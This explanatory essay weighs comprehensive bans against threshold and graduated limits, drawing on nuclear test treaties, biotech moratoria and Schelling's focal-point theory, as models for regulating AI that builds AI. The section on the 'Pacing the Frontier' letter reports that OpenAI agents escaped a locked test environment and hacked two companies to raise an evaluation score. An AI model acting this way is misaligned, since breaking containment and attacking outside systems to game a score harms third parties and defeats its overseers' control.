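# Threshold Bans and Comprehensive Bans in Arms Control and Biotechnology as Models for AI

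## What threshold bans and comprehensive bans are

Threshold bans and comprehensive bans are two ways of limiting a dangerous technology. A comprehensive ban forbids an activity at any scale, while a threshold ban forbids it only above a stated quantity. Governments have tried both on nuclear tests, and the same choice comes up in rules on missile exports and some kinds of biological research. Governments now face this choice with AI as well. They could forbid AI systems from building their successors, or allow it up to some level and under some conditions.

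Both positions have prominent backers. Anthony Aguirre, president of the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, called on the AI company Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for a law that would make its competitors stop too (Future of Life Institute, *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legal "speed limits" instead (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Neither kind of limit has a track record with AI that builds AI, so most of the evidence on which kind lasts has to come from older technologies.

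### Five forms of limit

Describing what governments have done takes five categories rather than two. Nuclear testing provides examples of most of them.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996 is a comprehensive ban because it prohibits every nuclear explosion, whether for weapons or for any other purpose. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, prohibits underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons and permits smaller ones. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which Americans usually call the Limited Test Ban Treaty, is a partial ban, meaning that it forbids some kinds of an activity and allows others. It prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground.

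Partial bans and threshold bans both leave part of an activity legal. A threshold ban divides the activity by amount, which someone has to measure, while a partial ban divides it by kind, which requires someone to classify each case. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, for example, banned nuclear tests in the open air but set no limit on the size of underground tests. The United States could therefore legally explode a bomb of nearly five megatons beneath an Alaskan island in 1971, although exploding a bomb a thousand times smaller in the open air would have broken the treaty.

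A moratorium is a halt declared to be temporary, with or without an end date. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced one in October 1991, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests for a year and invited the United States to do the same. A conditional pathway permits an activity only once listed conditions are met and a regulator approves. Britain has regulated mitochondrial donation this way since 2015. The technique uses part of a donor's egg to spare a child an inherited disease, and clinics may offer it only if they have a licence and the regulator has approved the individual case. "Graduated limit" is a looser term for any rule whose requirements become stricter as risk rises, including thresholds, tiers and case-by-case review.

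Real regimes mix these forms. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline*, a 1992 US law required a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing, then allowed tests only under strict conditions, and then imposed a comprehensive ban from the end of September 1996, with an escape clause if another country tested. The United States never tested under those conditions. Its last test took place on 23 September 1992, nine days before President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed the law.

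The treaties also do not fit their names exactly. Under the 1963 treaty, radioactive debris from permitted tests had to stay within the borders of the testing state. The comprehensive treaty nearly became a threshold treaty with a low limit. In 1993 the Clinton administration drafted a plan for a one-kiloton limit instead of a full ban, and in 1995 the Pentagon backed a limit of 500 tons. President Clinton did not settle on what he called a "true zero-yield" ban until August 1995.

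AI bills have begun to combine the forms in the same way. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026 would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require that department's approval before a company releases a system (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). The success or failure of a mixed regime like this is evidence for or against bans or thresholds only if one can tell which provision caused it.

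### The main cases in order

In 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to agree on a full nuclear test ban, but they disagreed over on-site inspections and signed the partial ban instead. The 150-kiloton threshold followed in 1974. In 1987 the G7 governments announced the Missile Technology Control Regime, shared guidelines restricting exports of missiles able to carry a 500-kilogram payload at least 300 kilometres. The comprehensive test ban opened for signature in September 1996. In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research (experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties) that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause ended in December 2017. Calls for a moratorium on heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos in ways the resulting child can pass on, began in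 2015. They grew louder after November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from embryos he had edited. In March 2019 a group of scientists and ethicists, including the geneticist Eric Lander, proposed a global moratorium.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

A treaty takes effect in stages, so the date attached to it can be misleading. A government that signs a treaty accepts the text and signals that it intends to join. General treaty law then obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but the detailed terms do not yet bind it. A state formally commits to those terms by ratifying the treaty. Each country's own law determines who must consent to ratification; in the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must do so, which is 67 votes if all of them attend. The treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it when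 it enters into force, and each treaty sets its own condition for that.

The 1963 treaty entered into force about two months after it was signed. The 1974 treaty took sixteen years, until December 1990, largely because of doubts about verification, or how parties check that others are complying. The 1996 treaty has the most demanding condition of the three, since 44 named states with nuclear expertise must all ratify it. Steven Pifer (2024), in *The logic for US ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, counted nine that had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. (The Arms Control Association still gave the number as eight in April 2025, apparently leaving out Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023.) By Pifer's count, 187 states had signed and 177 had ratified, but the treaty was still not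 in force.

Some limits skip these stages. The missile regime is a political understanding, so there is nothing to ratify. The 2014 research pause applied only to US government funding, so privately funded laboratories and foreign laboratories with their own funding could continue.

### Yield, training compute and automated AI research

A threshold needs a quantity, which for nuclear tests is yield, the energy released by the explosion. Yield is measured in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT. The limit of 150 kilotons is about ten times the yield of the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. Zero yield, the standard behind the 1996 treaty, means that no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. Laboratories may still run "subcritical" experiments, which do not produce one. Yield is convenient because it is a physical fact about a single event, and outsiders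 can estimate it from the shaking of the ground.

The nearest equivalent in AI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. American rules often use a figure of 10^26 operations. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading AI chip of the early 2020s, would need about 3,200 years to reach that figure. Thirty thousand of them running at full speed would need about 39 days.

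Training compute, however, is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the danger it is meant to limit. It is useful only to the extent that it tracks that danger. If developers learn to train more capable models with the same number of operations, a fixed threshold will track the danger less closely.

Automated AI research is harder to quantify. The term covers AI development work, up to the training of a successor model, that AI systems do with little or no human involvement. Many people in the debate use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) for the loop that would result, in which each system builds a better one. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research.

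How close AI is to recursive self-improvement depends a good deal on what one measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It uses "full recursive self-improvement" only for a later stage, when systems can build their successors entirely. The Future of Life Institute, citing Anthropic's stock-market filing, reports that Claude, the company's model, writes over 90% of its own code. A third measure is the pace of progress. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a report that Anthropic commissioned from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the company's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would earlier have risen in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, "with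 substantial uncertainty".

These figures are not interchangeable. A system could write nearly all of its successor's code while people still chose every experiment, and the successor would still be largely a human project. None of the three marks a point at which AI development becomes automated. A threshold ban would have to pick such a point, and a comprehensive ban would face much the same problem in defining what it forbids.

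### What it means for a limit to hold up

People mean different things when they say an arms control agreement "worked." The simplest test is whether the parties obeyed it. A second is whether the limit kept its meaning, since technology can change what is possible within a limit even when the number or definition that sets it stays the same. A third is whether the most capable actors joined, because without them a limit achieves little even if every party obeys it. A fourth is whether the limit survived political change, such as a new government or a collapse in relations between the parties. The last is whether it reduced the danger. That is the goal, and the other tests matter mainly because passing them is supposed to help achieve it.

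A ban often succeeds by some measures and not by others. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty entered into force quickly, its line between atmospheric and underground tests is as clear today as it was then, and it has outlived the Soviet Union. Its coverage was weaker, because France and China stayed out and went on testing in the atmosphere. The treaty moved American, British and Soviet tests underground, which cut the fallout that had alarmed the public, including the strontium found in children's teeth. But the superpowers kept testing underground and developing new warheads, so someone concerned mainly about the arms race could judge the treaty a failure.

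The 1996 treaty has nearly the reverse profile, with a poor legal record but a much better one in state practice. It has never entered into force, the US Senate rejected it in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and Russia has withdrawn its ratification. Yet Pifer counts more than 2,000 nuclear tests in the sixty years to 2005 and only six in the following eighteen, all by North Korea. The treaty does not deserve all the credit for that decline. The Soviet Union, France and the United States had each declared a moratorium by the end of 1992, more than a year before negotiations on the treaty began, although France later broke off its moratorium for a last series of tests. India and Pakistan, the two countries that tested in 1998, had not signed the treaty.

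A state can break a ban without creating much danger. The US government has voiced concern that China and Russia may have carried out very small nuclear tests in breach of the test-ban treaty's zero-yield standard. The US National Research Council concluded in 2012 that tests below one ton of yield might escape detection, but it could identify no significant advantage that a state would gain from them. If China and Russia did carry out such tests, that would be evidence that states disobey the treaty, but hardly evidence that it fails to limit danger.

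The tests also diverge for a more general reason. A ceiling of 150 kilotons was easy to obey because it left room for a great deal of weapons work, so good compliance with it is weak evidence that states will restrain themselves when a limit requires them to give up work they want to do. When a ban is strict, the states that most want the activity have the most reason not to join. India announced in 1996 that it would not sign the comprehensive treaty, and it tested two years later. Compliance figures that count only the parties to a strict ban therefore overstate how well it restrains states, because they leave out those that refused to join.

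Whether a ban survives politically is also an imperfect measure of its success. A moratorium that ends on schedule has not failed, and the 2014 research pause should be judged partly on what replaced it. A threshold may survive for decades because it no longer constrains anyone.

Reducing the danger is also the hardest of these results to establish, because it requires a comparison with a world without the limit. Seismologists can count the explosions that occur but not the ones a treaty prevented, and nobody can say with much confidence what the testing states would have learned from those. Pifer argues, for instance, that a ban on testing could severely hinder any Chinese effort to shrink its warheads and fit more of them on each missile. His judgement is reasonable, but it rests on an estimate of what China would do if it were free to test.

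## The case for comprehensive bans

Much of the case for comprehensive bans concerns how rivals behave around a limit, so supporters need not think that every small instance of an activity is dangerous. The argument goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that adversaries can settle on "none" without negotiating, but may ask of any other limit why it should not be a little higher.

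### Zero as a focal point

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Thomas Schelling (1980) asked how people reach agreement when they cannot talk. In one of his puzzles, two players each claim part of $100 in writing, without consulting each other. If the claims add up to $100 or less, each player gets what they claimed; otherwise, neither gets anything. Claims of $55 and $45 would work as well as an even split, but neither player has any reason to expect the other to think of them. Of the 40 people who tried the puzzle, 36 wrote $50.

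Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning the option that each side expects the other to expect, usually because it is simple or unique. It need not be fair. In another puzzle, two commanders had to divide a map between their troops and would fight if their lines did not match. Fourteen players on each side drew the line along the river, while the fifteen who ignored the river drew fourteen different lines. Schelling said these trials were informal, but the pattern is clear.

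Focal points also give a negotiator somewhere to stop. Someone who has demanded 60 per cent can retreat to 50 and hold there, but a retreat to 49 suggests that they will retreat further.

Schelling thought adversaries in war could converge on a complete ban more easily than on a partial limit. The European powers did not use poison gas on one another's armies in the Second World War, and he doubted that they could have converged on any rule except "no gas". A rule allowing "some gas" would have needed terms on how much, where and against whom. He made the same point about nuclear weapons in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in a passage reprinted in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026): "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?"

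Schelling also proposed a test in which several people separately write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, in as much detail as they like, and win a prize only if their limits match. He predicted that people who wrote something simple and absolute would match others, while those who specified sizes, targets or warnings would match few or none. He presented the test only as a way to give "simple" and "obvious" an objective meaning, not as proof of which limits last.

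The American debate before the 1996 test ban fits the argument fairly well. Officials considered two low limits before zero, and there was little reason to choose either over a slightly higher or lower one.

This argument has a gap, because Schelling was writing mainly about tacit bargaining, in which enemies signal by what they do. Governments negotiating a treaty can write down any number, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with 150 kilotons. Schelling believed that focal points still matter when people can talk, but with "lesser force". His examples also include lines other than zero, such as the 38th parallel in Korea, an arbitrary line that was on everybody's map. His theory supports choosing a conspicuous limit, and zero is often the most conspicuous one available.

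A single breach could also do more damage to a comprehensive ban than a test slightly over the limit would do to a threshold. Schelling expected the main inhibition on using nuclear weapons in limited wars to disappear with their first use, though that prospect gives every party a reason not to be first.

### Disputes over amount and industries below the line

Under a threshold ban, a government that detects the activity must also show that it exceeded the limit. Suppose seismologists estimate a test at 170 kilotons, with a margin of error from 120 to 240. If the limit is 150, the test may or may not have been legal, and the accused state can dispute the geological assumptions behind the estimate for years. Under a comprehensive ban, the accuser only has to show that the explosion was nuclear. A comprehensive ban does not, however, make small or hidden violations easier to detect.

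A threshold also leaves a legal activity just beneath it, with trained staff, equipment and investors who would profit from a higher limit. The underground tests that continued after 1963 kept the weapons laboratories in practice. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) raise a similar worry about AI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence. Their treaty would leave existing AI chips running under monitoring, and they concede that a state that abandoned it could then move quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and their supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more. The team still chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

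A ban announced today would come too late to prevent an AI industry from forming. In his talk on the proposal, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compared AI with the chemicals that governments agreed to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer. He put the market for those chemicals at around $10 billion and the stock-market value of Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, at $4 trillion. Annual sales and share values are not directly comparable, and Scher guessed that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the chemical market was. Even on that estimate, a ban would face much more commercial resistance than the Montreal Protocol did.

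### Stigma

A ban may also change what people regard as acceptable. In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow warned that nuclear war within a decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically cut their arsenals. The war did not happen, though Schelling (2005) recalled in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, that nobody seemed to find the warning extravagant at the time.

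In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (1999) argued that a moral prohibition on using nuclear weapons had developed alongside deterrence. She judged deterrence, or fear of retaliation, "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation for why no state has used the weapons since 1945. Deterrence does not easily explain why Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union lost a long war in Afghanistan without using them, since neither opponent had them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?*, Tannenwald credits antinuclear movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations with much of the stigma, but also credits the eventual stalemate between the superpowers.

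Richard Price made a related argument about poison gas in *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997). Armies accept many other cruel weapons, so cruelty alone cannot explain why gas became forbidden. Price traced the difference partly to diplomacy that had treated gas as a separate category since the Hague declaration of 1899. The declaration itself covered only gas projectiles, so when Germany released chlorine from cylinders in 1915, its defenders could say that no projectile had been involved.

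A threshold makes stigma harder to build because it marks smaller amounts as acceptable. Schelling observed in the 1960s that a programme of "nuclear dynamite" for moving earth would help erode the distinction between nuclear and ordinary explosives, while a suspension of nuclear tests would probably strengthen it. Decades later he regretted the US Senate's rejection of the comprehensive test ban for the same reason. According to Peter Levine's blog, Schelling said ratification would have sent the message that nuclear weapons "are under a curse; we don't even want them tested."

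It is hard to tell how much the stigma contributes to the non-use of nuclear weapons. Tannenwald herself notes that realists would say the tradition of non-use reflects the interests of the powerful nuclear states, and rationalists would say that a convention against such destructive weapons is simply sensible. More important for AI, the taboo is on *using* nuclear weapons. It has coexisted with large arsenals and decades of weapons development, so it is only indirect evidence that a stigma could stop governments or companies from building something.

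### Choosing a limit before the danger is known

A threshold has to be set at a particular level, but nobody may know at what level a new technology becomes dangerous. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not how far away it is, so it is sensible to brake early.

The argument is strongest where an error cannot be undone. A 200-kiloton nuclear test would violate a treaty with a 150-kiloton limit, but the world could still respond afterwards. Scher and colleagues worry that a sufficiently capable AI system would leave no chance to respond. They also point out that once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to control the running of AI systems as well as their training, which would require more intrusive measures.

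This is a good argument for stopping early, but it does not by itself justify a limit of zero, because a threshold set far below the suspected danger would also leave a safety margin. The institute's own draft takes this approach to training, prohibiting runs above 10^24 operations and requiring approval and monitoring for a range below that.

### What the AI proposals would forbid

The best-known appeals for AI bans differ a good deal in what they would prohibit and for how long. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched at the United Nations in September 2025, has more than 300 prominent signatories. It urges governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The organisers define these as prohibitions on uses or behaviours "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", a definition that sounds comprehensive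 and permanent.

The call does not, however, endorse any particular red line. One of its examples would prohibit AI systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves "without explicit human authorization". If authorisation is enough to make self-improvement legal, this is closer to a conditional pathway than a comprehensive ban. The call also refers to "shared thresholds", and cites as a precedent an OpenAI policy that halts development only until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

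The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be a moratorium with no fixed end date, lasting until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 70,000 signatures, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among the early signatories. The statement does not specify who would decide that a consensus exists, or which work on less capable systems would count as developing superintelligence.

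The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft answers more of these questions. Besides limiting training, it would ban research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification, and forbid large concentrations of AI chips outside monitored facilities. People could still use existing models, and developers could build specialised systems such as self-driving cars. The institute's team includes the research ban because better algorithms would otherwise let developers make more capable models within the training limit. They expect that the halt could last for decades. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and strong controls on misuse. They say that bans are not usually the best way to handle dangerous technologies, but defend this one as an exception.

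The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, used the language of a ban on 30 November 2026, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions prime ministers. He urged nations to "draw a line in the sand" behind the principle that humans must always retain control over AI systems. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

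- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham's principle has no expiry date, but he did not name any activity that the compact would forbid. Most of the guardrails concern how companies develop AI, so they would fit a system of graduated limits better than a comprehensive ban. The first guardrail could be much stricter. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter to Burnham from the government's AI Security Institute, which reported "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If governments required developers to ensure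 this before building advanced models, nobody could currently comply, and the guardrail would amount to a moratorium.

### The factual claims behind the case

Schelling's argument applies to AI only if there is a line that rivals would recognise without much discussion. Nuclear explosives have one, since everybody knows the difference between a small nuclear bomb and a large conventional one. AI assistance in AI research, however, ranges from completing a line of code to running a whole project. The clearest line would be no AI assistance at all, which none of the four proposals asks for. Separate groups of officials would probably not define "superintelligence" or "human control" the same way, though both terms may be good descriptions of what people fear.

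The case also depends on outsiders being able to detect violations. Scher estimates that the top AI companies have only 1,000 or 2,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview, though he calls whether a research ban could be verified a "question mark". He adds that counting people works only while people do most of the research. That condition is already weakening. In the letter that Faisal quotes, the AI Security Institute told Burnham that OpenAI valued its use of research agents in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding equity.

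The most capable countries would also have to take part. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They think the United States and China could get most other states to join a halt, but acknowledge that neither government was then worried enough to agree to one.

Whether governments become worried enough to accept a ban may depend on whether they think they could control a superintelligence. A nuclear arsenal gives its owner an advantage, which is why states have been reluctant to give theirs up. Scher argues that a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so no government would gain from having one. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to obey a ban even if they suspected a rival of cheating. A ban would be a much larger sacrifice for leaders who expected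 to control the system, because they would see a decisive advantage in building it first.

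## The case for thresholds and graduated limits

Supporters of thresholds argue that some governments would probably not obey a complete ban, though they can accept that a ban would remove more of the danger if every government obeyed it. A limit that leaves part of an activity legal requires each government to give up less, so more governments may accept it, and those that do have less reason to cheat.

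### What a limit above zero offers

When talks on a full nuclear test ban failed in 1963, the negotiators could still agree to stop testing in the open air because each side could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. For the same reason, negotiators can limit the size of tests by setting a threshold at the level where their instruments reliably detect violations. A ban at zero also covers tests too small to detect, so an honest government has to trust that its rivals are not running them.

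A limit above zero also preserves benefits that a ban would forfeit. Britain's licensing of mitochondrial donation gives some families a chance of a healthy child that a prohibition would deny them. The benefits of AI could be much larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If even a much weaker version of that forecast is right, a halt lasting decades would lead to many deaths that AI could have prevented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would preserve some of AI's benefits by leaving today's models in use.

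Those benefits can also persuade reluctant states to join a treaty. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states that renounce nuclear weapons keep access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined despite this offer.

Finally, governments can start with a loose threshold and lower it if the activity proves more dangerous than they thought, though the same procedure would also let them raise it.

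### Rules and standards

Legal theorists have studied a related choice, between rules and standards. A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while an order to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguished them by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules usually take more work to create, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess what they require and officials have to decide each case. Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to behave as the law intends when they can cheaply find out how a rule applies to them.

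Suppose a government wants to stop new AI models from speeding up AI research too much. It could write a rule that no company may use a new model for such research until 60 days after training, or a standard that no company may use one in a way that makes progress dangerously fast. Say the studies behind the rule cost $30 million and checking the dates costs $50,000 per model, while the standard costs $2 million to write and $3 million per model to investigate. On these invented figures, the rule costs more in total for up to nine models and less for ten or more.

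The rule also delays harmless models for 60 days and can allow dangerous ones to be used from day 61. Investigators applying the standard could in principle judge both kinds of model correctly, but they would depend on evidence from the company, which knows its model better than they do and profits from a lenient decision. If a mistake could be catastrophic, these errors matter far more than the administrative costs.

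Kaplow's analysis is useful for choosing between kinds of graduated limit, such as a fixed threshold and case-by-case review, but it does not favour thresholds over bans. A comprehensive ban is also a rule, and is often easier to write because nobody has to choose a number. To argue against a ban, supporters of thresholds have to rely mainly on the benefits of the permitted activity and on the claim that governments will not agree to a ban.

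### Why an unattainable ban could be worse than a limit

Suppose a full ban would end a danger but has a 20 per cent chance of adoption, while a threshold would halve the danger and has an 80 per cent chance. Negotiators who can pursue only one should choose the threshold, because on average it would remove 40 per cent of the danger, compared with 20 per cent for the ban. With those odds, the ban is the better choice only if the threshold would remove less than a quarter of the danger.

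A failed attempt at a ban may also do harm. The activity continues without limits while governments negotiate. If only the cautious governments sign, they give up their own work while the others continue. A halt that later collapses could be worse still. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Anton Leicht (2026) thinks it would be a blunder to stop AI progress and then resume it "in a worse position later on".

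The nuclear record only partly supports this argument. Modest limits can be slow to achieve, as the long wait for the 1974 treaty shows, and nuclear testing has nearly stopped even though the 1996 ban is not in force. Negotiators can also ask for a ban and settle for a limit, so they do not always have to choose between them at the start.

Some people who would prefer a full ban support thresholds as a step toward one. They argue that parties to a threshold treaty learn to measure and inspect, find that the limit has not endangered them, and become willing to lower it. The nuclear test treaties of 1963, 1974 and 1996 fit this account, but the earlier limits may instead have delayed the full ban by reducing the pressure for it.

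### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People in the AI industry usually call this approach "pacing". Leicht describes it as choosing the speed of AI development, faster when security and resilience are adequate and slower when further acceleration would overwhelm institutions. He also says nobody yet knows what pacing would mean in practice.

The term was the title of an open letter that AI company employees published on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for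 new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, including Amodei and staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI's endorsement placed the need "at some point in the future". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defended preparing early, arguing that without groundwork companies and governments would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

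People probably support building a brake more readily than they agree on when to use it. That helps explain why the letter attracted so many signatures. But the signatures are weak evidence of which limit AI workers would accept, because both people who want a ban and people who expect never to need one could sign the letter.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei went further in September, when he argued that current models are capable enough to study usefully. He believed that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones of the time. He compared such work to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

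In Part 2, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation on frontier AI companies. The first three concern scrutiny. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside each company, as supervisors do in some banks.

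The government could also block a release or an internal training run if it posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants these decisions to follow a defined administrative process, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, called the result close to "a license to train".

The fourth principle is the speed limit. Amodei regards recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, from AI that filters training data to AI that builds its successor without human understanding, and he wants to draw a line somewhere between the two. He proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which companies could not use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later ones. A regulator could extend the period substantially. In Kaplow's terms, the number of days is a rule, but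 "significantly greater" is a standard, so companies could dispute which models the waiting period covered.

The fifth principle would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels unless their safety and security had improved to match. In September, Amodei also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer rather than only slowing the companies down.

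Anthropic itself has adopted a milder version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to commercial pressure. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks.

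Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be built safely. The first reason is strong against a pause by the United States alone, but much weaker against a halt that China also observed and both sides could verify. The third is the most contested. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that Amodei gives no argument for his claim that careful work can make the risks acceptably small.

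On the same day, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Stephen Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". His criticism is too harsh if someone outside the companies judges the safeguards, but Parekh found no role for government and no means of enforcement in the proposal.

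### Replies from both sides

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses running many small custom models cannot.

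The objection is weaker against a law that covers only frontier companies, such as the one Amodei proposes. It would become stronger if cheaper training let small developers reach the frontier, or if lawmakers extended the rules to small models, some of which also worry safety advocates. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) raised a related complaint. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should police itself. His complaint is a stronger reason to distrust voluntary limits than to reject a law.

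Other critics think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) supported much of it but estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both papers rely on models by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so their estimates are not independent, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain. Still, the estimated delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

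The mathematician Olle Häggström wants development to stop altogether. He had compared Amodei's September proposal to a car in fog, the same image Scher uses, slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

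### What the case assumes

A threshold makes sense only if some level of the activity is tolerably safe and regulators can tell where that level is. For AI, regulators would have to judge, before a model does any harm, how capable it is and whether its safeguards are good enough. Lifland doubts they can do this without contested judgements, given the current state of risk assessment. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which is a cruder limit but requires less judgement about each model.

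The time gained also has to be long enough to make AI safer. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. A country acting alone could not slow down for that long without losing its lead. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei himself puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A wait of 60 to 90 days might fit within that margin, but several years would not. If Lifland is right, even a graduated limit would need China's agreement, and it would lose one of its main advantages over a ban, that one country could adopt it alone.

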